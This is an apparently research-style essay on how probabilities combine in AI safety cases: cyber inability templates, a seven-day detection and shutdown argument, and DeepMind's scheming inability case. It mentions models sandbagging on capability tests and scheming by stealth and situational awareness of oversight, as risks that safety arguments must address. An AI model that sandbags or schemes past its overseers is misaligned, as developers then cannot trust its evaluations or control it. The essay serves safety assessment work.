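Carlsmith's forecast runs to 2070, and its outcome will provide little evidence about whether six premises were better than three. If no catastrophe happens, that will favour a forecast of 5% over one of 30% by a ratio of only 0.95 to 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. Distinguishing a 5% forecast from a 10% one is harder still. If 5% were correct, it would take about 140 comparable, independent events, on average, before the results favoured it over 10% by ten to one. There is only one event of this kind to forecast, and if a catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to evaluate the forecasts.

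Cyberattacks happen every year, so the misuse models could in principle be tested. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that a predicted tenfold rise in damage would look wrong if yearly losses stayed flat. But attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide their losses, which leaves little data on how often each step succeeds. A wrong total could also come from a bad estimate of the number of attackers, so it wouldn't show whether the estimates for the steps were wrong.

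Individual premises will resolve sooner than the whole forecast. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's other estimates but becomes certain of the first premise should raise his 5.1% to 7.9%, and someone certain of the first three should raise it to 25%. Good Judgment could ask the same superforecasters for new estimates of the later premises each time an earlier one comes true. If the new estimates were regularly higher than the conditional estimates from 2023, that would suggest the forecasters had not fully imagined the earlier premises being true, although other news since then could also have changed their minds.

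## Splitting and merging the subclaims of a cyber inability argument

The cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues is detailed enough to show how splitting and merging affect a realistic safety argument, although the probabilities have to be invented. Its main claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides this into a claim about conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and a claim about novel attacks, which nobody has seen yet.

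For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is an amateur with some technical background and up to $1,000 to spend, who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer claims the AI model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

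To test this, the template uses two suites of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player proves success by finding a string hidden in the target system. One suite tests whether the model can find flaws, and the other tests whether it can exploit them. The developer claims that the model scored below an apprentice on both, and that neither weak elicitation nor sandbagging made the scores understate its ability.

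Nearly every step has a side-claim about completeness, such as the claim that the list of risk models includes the easiest ways to cause harm. Goemans and colleagues assume three of these without giving evidence. The first, that every attack is either conventional or novel, is true by definition. The other two could be false. One is that the tasks are adequate if the developer has chosen the right exercises and passing score, and the other is that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only ways the tests could miss an ability.

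Testing cannot rule out novel attacks, so the developer promises to watch for them after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the system offline if necessary. Barrett, Fox and colleagues restated this promise as the claim that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. A related claim is that a novel attack would cause no more than $1 billion of harm in that time.

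Goemans and colleagues give no probabilities. They state even the limit on acceptable risk in words, because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical limit and that linking test scores to one would make the methods seem more rigorous than they are. Barrett, Fox and colleagues gave numbers for the seven-day claim "for the sake of illustration".

### Seven components and a confidence of 17%

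The seven-day claim has three subclaims. Each has a confidence based on its evidence and a side-claim about whether that evidence is trustworthy.

| Subclaim | Confidence from evidence | Confidence in side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection | 90% | 90% | 81% |
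| The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The seventh component is a side-claim, with 80% confidence, that the three activities follow one another without delay. Multiplying the confidences in the three branches gives 22%, and including the seventh component lowers this to 17%, which Barrett, Fox and colleagues round to 0.2 in their diagram. The doubts about the seven components add up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts method gives zero confidence.

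They then asked how high the inputs would have to be for 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If all seven inputs are equal, each must be about 99.3% under either rule, which they expect to be extremely difficult. The fragment is only a small part of a safety case, and an argument with ten times as many inputs would need about 99.93% for each.

Two statements in their explanation are wrong. One is that the sum of doubts assumes independent claims, when it holds however the claims depend on one another.

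They also write that the chance of at least one failure equals the sum of the doubts when the failures are independent, but the condition should be that the failures are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can happen together. With two doubts of 10%, the chance of at least one failure is 20% if the failures are mutually exclusive and 19% if they are independent. In the seven-day example, adding the doubts would give a 150% chance of failure, while the correct figure for independent failures is 83%.

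Neither mistake affects the calculated results, but both affect which rule an assessor should choose when the dependence is unknown. The sum of doubts is the safe choice for a lower limit, but it may not be the most accurate estimate. When King and colleagues compared several rules on one benchmark for AI agents, the product did better than the sum of doubts, which also did well.

### Figures from a panel of language models

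A real assessment would need a source for the seven inputs. Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose a panel of language models. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts in 40 roles. The copies made forecasts, received a summary of the others' answers and forecast again, for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's forecasts were better calibrated and less extreme than the site's.

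They then asked the panel about eight objections to the template. The panel gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the objections that cyber risks may outpace monitoring and that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. It gave only 19% to the eighth objection, that a model could scheme its way past fine-tuning.

If the eight objections are independent, the chance that all of them are false is about 1 in 3,700. Without that assumption, the panel's answers are compatible with a chance as high as 27%. A true objection also doesn't necessarily defeat the argument, since a developer with a strong incentive to keep a system running may still shut it down. Barrett, Fox and colleagues expected further work on the safety case to deal with most of the objections.

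Across ten runs, the panel's answers typically varied by 4 to 7 points, so the method gives repeatable answers, though they can still be biased. A panel that tends to avoid extreme probabilities would be unlikely to give any component 99.3%, however good the evidence.

### What an estimate of 60% already includes

The calculation depends on what the assessor meant by the 60% for detection. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) allows two ways of judging evidence. An assessor can consider everything at once, including whether the evidence is trustworthy, or can judge what the evidence shows if it is trustworthy and rate its trustworthiness separately as a side-claim.

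If the assessor already accounted for trustworthiness in the estimates of 60%, 90% and 80%, multiplying the three branches gives 43%. Including the side-claims would then count the same doubts twice and roughly halve the result, to 22%. If the assessor instead assumed that the evidence is trustworthy, the side-claims need to be included and 43% is too high. The estimates look the same in both cases, so a developer has to record whether the assessor already accounted for trustworthiness.

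Even when the side-claims belong in the calculation, 22% may be too low. The third subclaim rests on a successful rehearsal of the emergency protocol, and its side-claim is that the rehearsal resembled a real emergency. Multiplying 80% by 70% gives the chance that the rehearsal was realistic and the subclaim is true. It leaves out the chance that the rehearsal was unrealistic but the developer would still take the system offline in time.

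If each subclaim has a 50% chance of being true when its side-claim is false, the probabilities of the three branches rise from 48%, 81% and 56% to 58%, 86% and 71%, and their product rises from 22% to 35%. Including the seventh component would lower both products by a fifth.

### Thorough arguments and the correction factor

Barrett, Fox and colleagues observed that adding any uncertain claim lowers the result under both rules, so a more thorough safety case tends to get a lower score. For example, if a developer adds a subclaim, with 95% confidence, that someone is on duty at weekends to notice attacks, the product for the whole fragment falls from 17.4% to 16.5%.

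That fall is justified if the assessor had not thought about weekends when estimating detection at 60%, because 60% was then too high. If the 60% already allowed for weekends, the assessor should raise it to 63%, because the estimate now assumes that someone is on duty. The total then stays the same.

Bloomfield and Rushby noticed the same problem in their earlier work. In one of their examples, each claim rests on three subclaims and a side-claim. If confidence in every item at the bottom is 99%, confidence in the top claim is 96% with one level of argument, 85% with two and about 7% with four. They replied that larger arguments often have better support. For example, the standard for aircraft software lets developers of less critical software argue directly from the code to its high-level requirements. Developers of more critical software must also show that the code meets detailed requirements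 and that these meet the high-level ones. This adds a step to the argument, but the argument can deserve more confidence because each step is smaller.

To allow for this, Bloomfield and Rushby let an assessor multiply the calculated confidence by a factor f that reflects the strength of the justification. An assessor may also override the result for a step. Barrett, Fox and colleagues call such adjustments "ad-hoc and subjective" and warn that they make assessments harder to reproduce and compare. They suggest limiting the adjustments, using a transparent procedure, or at least requiring a written reason.

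Writing down the reason for the factor would often make the factor unnecessary. If small steps have better evidence, the assessor should already have given them higher probabilities, and applying the factor would count that evidence twice. If the product is too low because the subclaims share a cause, the assessor can use conditional estimates. In the earlier example of four tests by one team, replacing the product of 64% with the correct 79% has the same effect as multiplying by 1.23, but the 79% comes from stated assumptions that a reviewer can challenge.

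Coherence also limits the factor. If the seven-day claim requires all seven components, confidence in it cannot exceed 60%, the lowest confidence in any component, so the factor cannot exceed about 3.4. An assessor who chose a factor of about 5.5, the size needed to reach 95%, would contradict their own inputs.

Comparisons between possible improvements are less sensitive to these problems. Barrett, Fox and colleagues considered two objections: that some past attacks went unnoticed for weeks, and that staff under pressure would not follow the emergency protocol. They supposed that refuting the first would raise confidence in the relevant subclaim from 60% to 85%, and that refuting the second would raise it from 80% to 90%. The first change multiplies the final confidence by 1.42 and the second by 1.13, regardless of how the developer divides the rest of the argument. The sum of doubts can't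 be used to compare these improvements, because it gives zero even after the developer has refuted both objections.

### Whether the product is exact

Bloomfield and Rushby consider the product exact here because they read the detection and removal subclaims as already conditional. They probably meant revision and removal, since detection comes first and can't be conditional on an earlier step. Their figure of 22% also omits the side-claim that there are no delays between the activities, although their own method would include it in the product.

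The wording does not make the estimates conditional in the way the chain rule requires. The revision subclaim allows the developer five days from detection but doesn't specify that detection happened within a day, so an assessor could reasonably average over quick and slow detections. The chain rule requires the probability of a prompt revision given that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. That probability may be higher, because a developer with such monitoring is probably well organised.

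The removal subclaim is also ambiguous. Its one-day deadline starts when the top claim becomes false, but a system may become dangerous before anyone knows it. Read literally, the subclaim requires the developer to notice the danger and remove the system within a day. That would satisfy the seven-day limit by itself and make the other two subclaims unnecessary. The natural reading is that the day starts when the revised safety case shows the system is no longer safe, but that condition isn't in the subclaim.

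Barrett, Fox and colleagues did not present their numbers as conditional on earlier subclaims either. In their notation, each number is the probability of a subclaim given its own evidence. To multiply the numbers, they assumed independence, though they questioned that assumption. They chose the numbers for illustration, so there is no assessor's judgement to consult on whether they were conditional. Bloomfield and Rushby can interpret the numbers as conditional, but a real assessor might give different numbers when asked a conditional question.

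For example, suppose prompt detection would raise an assessor's confidence in revision from 81% to 90%, and success at both would raise confidence in removal from 56% to 70%. The three branches would then give a combined confidence of 30% instead of 22%.

The product would not be exact even with perfect conditional estimates, because the parent claim can be true when a subclaim is false. The limits of one, five and one days are only one way to divide the week. For example, a developer who takes three days to detect an attack, three to revise the safety case and one to remove the system still finishes on time.

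Suppose half of the late detections happen by the third day, and half of the prompt revisions take three days or less. If the activities are independent, this one alternative raises the result from 22% to 28%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues noticed that a quick revision leaves more time for removal, but treated this as a dependence between subclaims. This possibility also makes the subclaims stricter than the parent claim. One rehearsal of the whole response, from the first sign of an attack to shutdown, would test the seven-day limit directly.

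### Splitting and merging the capability branch

The claims about conventional attacks show another effect of division. The following confidences are invented and apply only to the amateur who wants to attack critical infrastructure:

- The exercises represent real attacks: 94%.
- The passing score is right: 93%.
- The testers drew out the model's full ability: 92%.
- The model was not sandbagging: 98%.
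- The low score for finding flaws is correct: 98%.
- The low score for exploiting flaws is correct: 98%.

If these six claims are independent, testers succeed at elicitation on both suites or on neither, and the model sandbags on both suites or on neither, then the chance that all six claims are true is 76%.

The template is a tree that puts the claims about elicitation and sandbagging under the result of a particular test. A developer who completes it would therefore state both claims twice, once for each suite. Multiplying every probability in the tree then counts the doubt about each claim twice.

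| How the developer divides the argument | Number of claims | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation and sandbagging stated separately for each suite | 8 | 68% |
| One claim for each suite, and one that the exercises and passing score are right | 3 | 68% |
| Elicitation and sandbagging stated once for both suites | 6 | 76% |
| A single claim | 1 | 76% |

Merging the eight claims into three leaves the result at 68%, because each of the two suite claims still contains the same doubts about elicitation and sandbagging. The six-claim version gives a higher and more accurate result than the three-claim version because it includes each shared doubt only once. The number of subclaims is therefore a poor guide to how far the product rule will underestimate confidence.

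Repeated subclaims become a bigger problem as the tree grows. With three risk models, two suites for each and two kinds of automated test for each suite, the claim about elicitation appears 12 times. If the same team did all the testing and an assessor is 95% confident in its elicitation, multiplying the confidence in all 12 copies gives 54%. The confidence should be 95% if elicitation succeeds or fails on all the tests together, and lower if it could fail on some tests but not others.

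Splitting elicitation from sandbagging matters much less. Goemans and colleagues cite fine-tuning as evidence for both claims, so the two may well be dependent. Multiplying their confidences of 92% and 98% gives about 90%, and the probability that both are true cannot exceed 92%, so splitting off the nearly certain claim can lower the result by at most about 2 points.

Adding subclaims can legitimately lower confidence when they cover doubts that were previously left out. The six claims omit the template's two unsupported assumptions about completeness. If an assessor assigns each assumption a 97% probability, independently of the rest, overall confidence falls from 76% to 71%.

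Treating subclaims as independent can instead overstate confidence when either of two findings would be enough to show safety. Goemans and colleagues count help with either finding or exploiting flaws as dangerous, so the model has to fail both suites. Another developer might argue that the amateur would need help with both stages, so failing either suite would show that the model is safe. With the same invented numbers, the correct result rises only from 76% to 79%, because most of the doubt is common to both suites. A developer who treated the two suite claims as independent would get 86%.

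A similar problem arises between risk models. Under the template, developers test the easiest ways to cause harm, because a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. Suppose an assessor assigns probabilities of 76%, 85% and 90% to three claims of inability, ordered from the easiest attack to the hardest. Multiplying these gives 58%. But if a model that cannot help with the easiest attack certainly cannot help with the others, the chance that all three claims are true is 76%. The chance is lower if a model might fail at the easiest attack but succeed at a harder one, which is plausible when the attacks need different skills, such as writing convincing emails and finding flaws in code.

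### Numbers in published safety cases

Google DeepMind's 2025 argument about scheming included no analysis of confidence, so readers had to combine its subclaims by judgement. This one argument does not show how other developers reach the conclusions in their 2025 and 2026 capability reports, or whether any of them multiply probabilities internally.

Outsiders can rarely redo the calculation. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report that leading AI developers do not currently provide a safety case for the AI model itself, although customers would benefit from one and could build it into the safety case for their own product.

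DeepMind's argument also shows why assessors need to know how subclaims combine before multiplying their probabilities. DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm, stealth and situational awareness (which includes knowing how its developers oversee it). If both are necessary, a model that lacks either one does not pose this danger. If an assessor is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and the two 10% doubts are independent, there is a 99% chance that it lacks at least one.

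But Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that both findings rest on the same method of testing. If a flaw in that method would make both findings wrong together, the second adds nothing and the figure is 90%. A stricter argument that requires the model to lack both abilities would get 81% if the doubts are independent. The outside reviewers recommended converting a disjunctive argument in DeepMind's case into a conjunctive one. Such a change can matter more than how finely the developer divides each part. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also recommends narrowing the top claim, which covered more kinds of harm than the evidence did. Narrowing a claim can justify more confidence in it even if its subclaims stay the same.

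Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues instead divide up a numerical risk limit in a safety case for an imaginary robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its code. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. They allow half of this risk for harm involving human malice and half for everything else. They then divide the second half equally between scheming and honest mistakes, so each of these may contribute at most 1 in 40,000.

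Dividing a risk allowance this way avoids the doubt that accumulates when confidences are multiplied, because the smaller allowances always add up to the original. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues justify adding them by assigning every harmful scenario to exactly one branch. That rule is stricter than necessary, because if two branches overlapped, adding their risks would overstate the total, which is a cautious error. Each scenario only has to appear in at least one branch.

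The allowances do not show how likely the developer is to stay within them. An assessor would still need to assign a confidence to each branch, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues considered their draft too immature for a confidence assessment. They also gave no derivation for the 1 in 10,000 limit. In future versions, they expect to drop the inability argument about scheming and rely on checks of the agent's code and physical controls on the robots.
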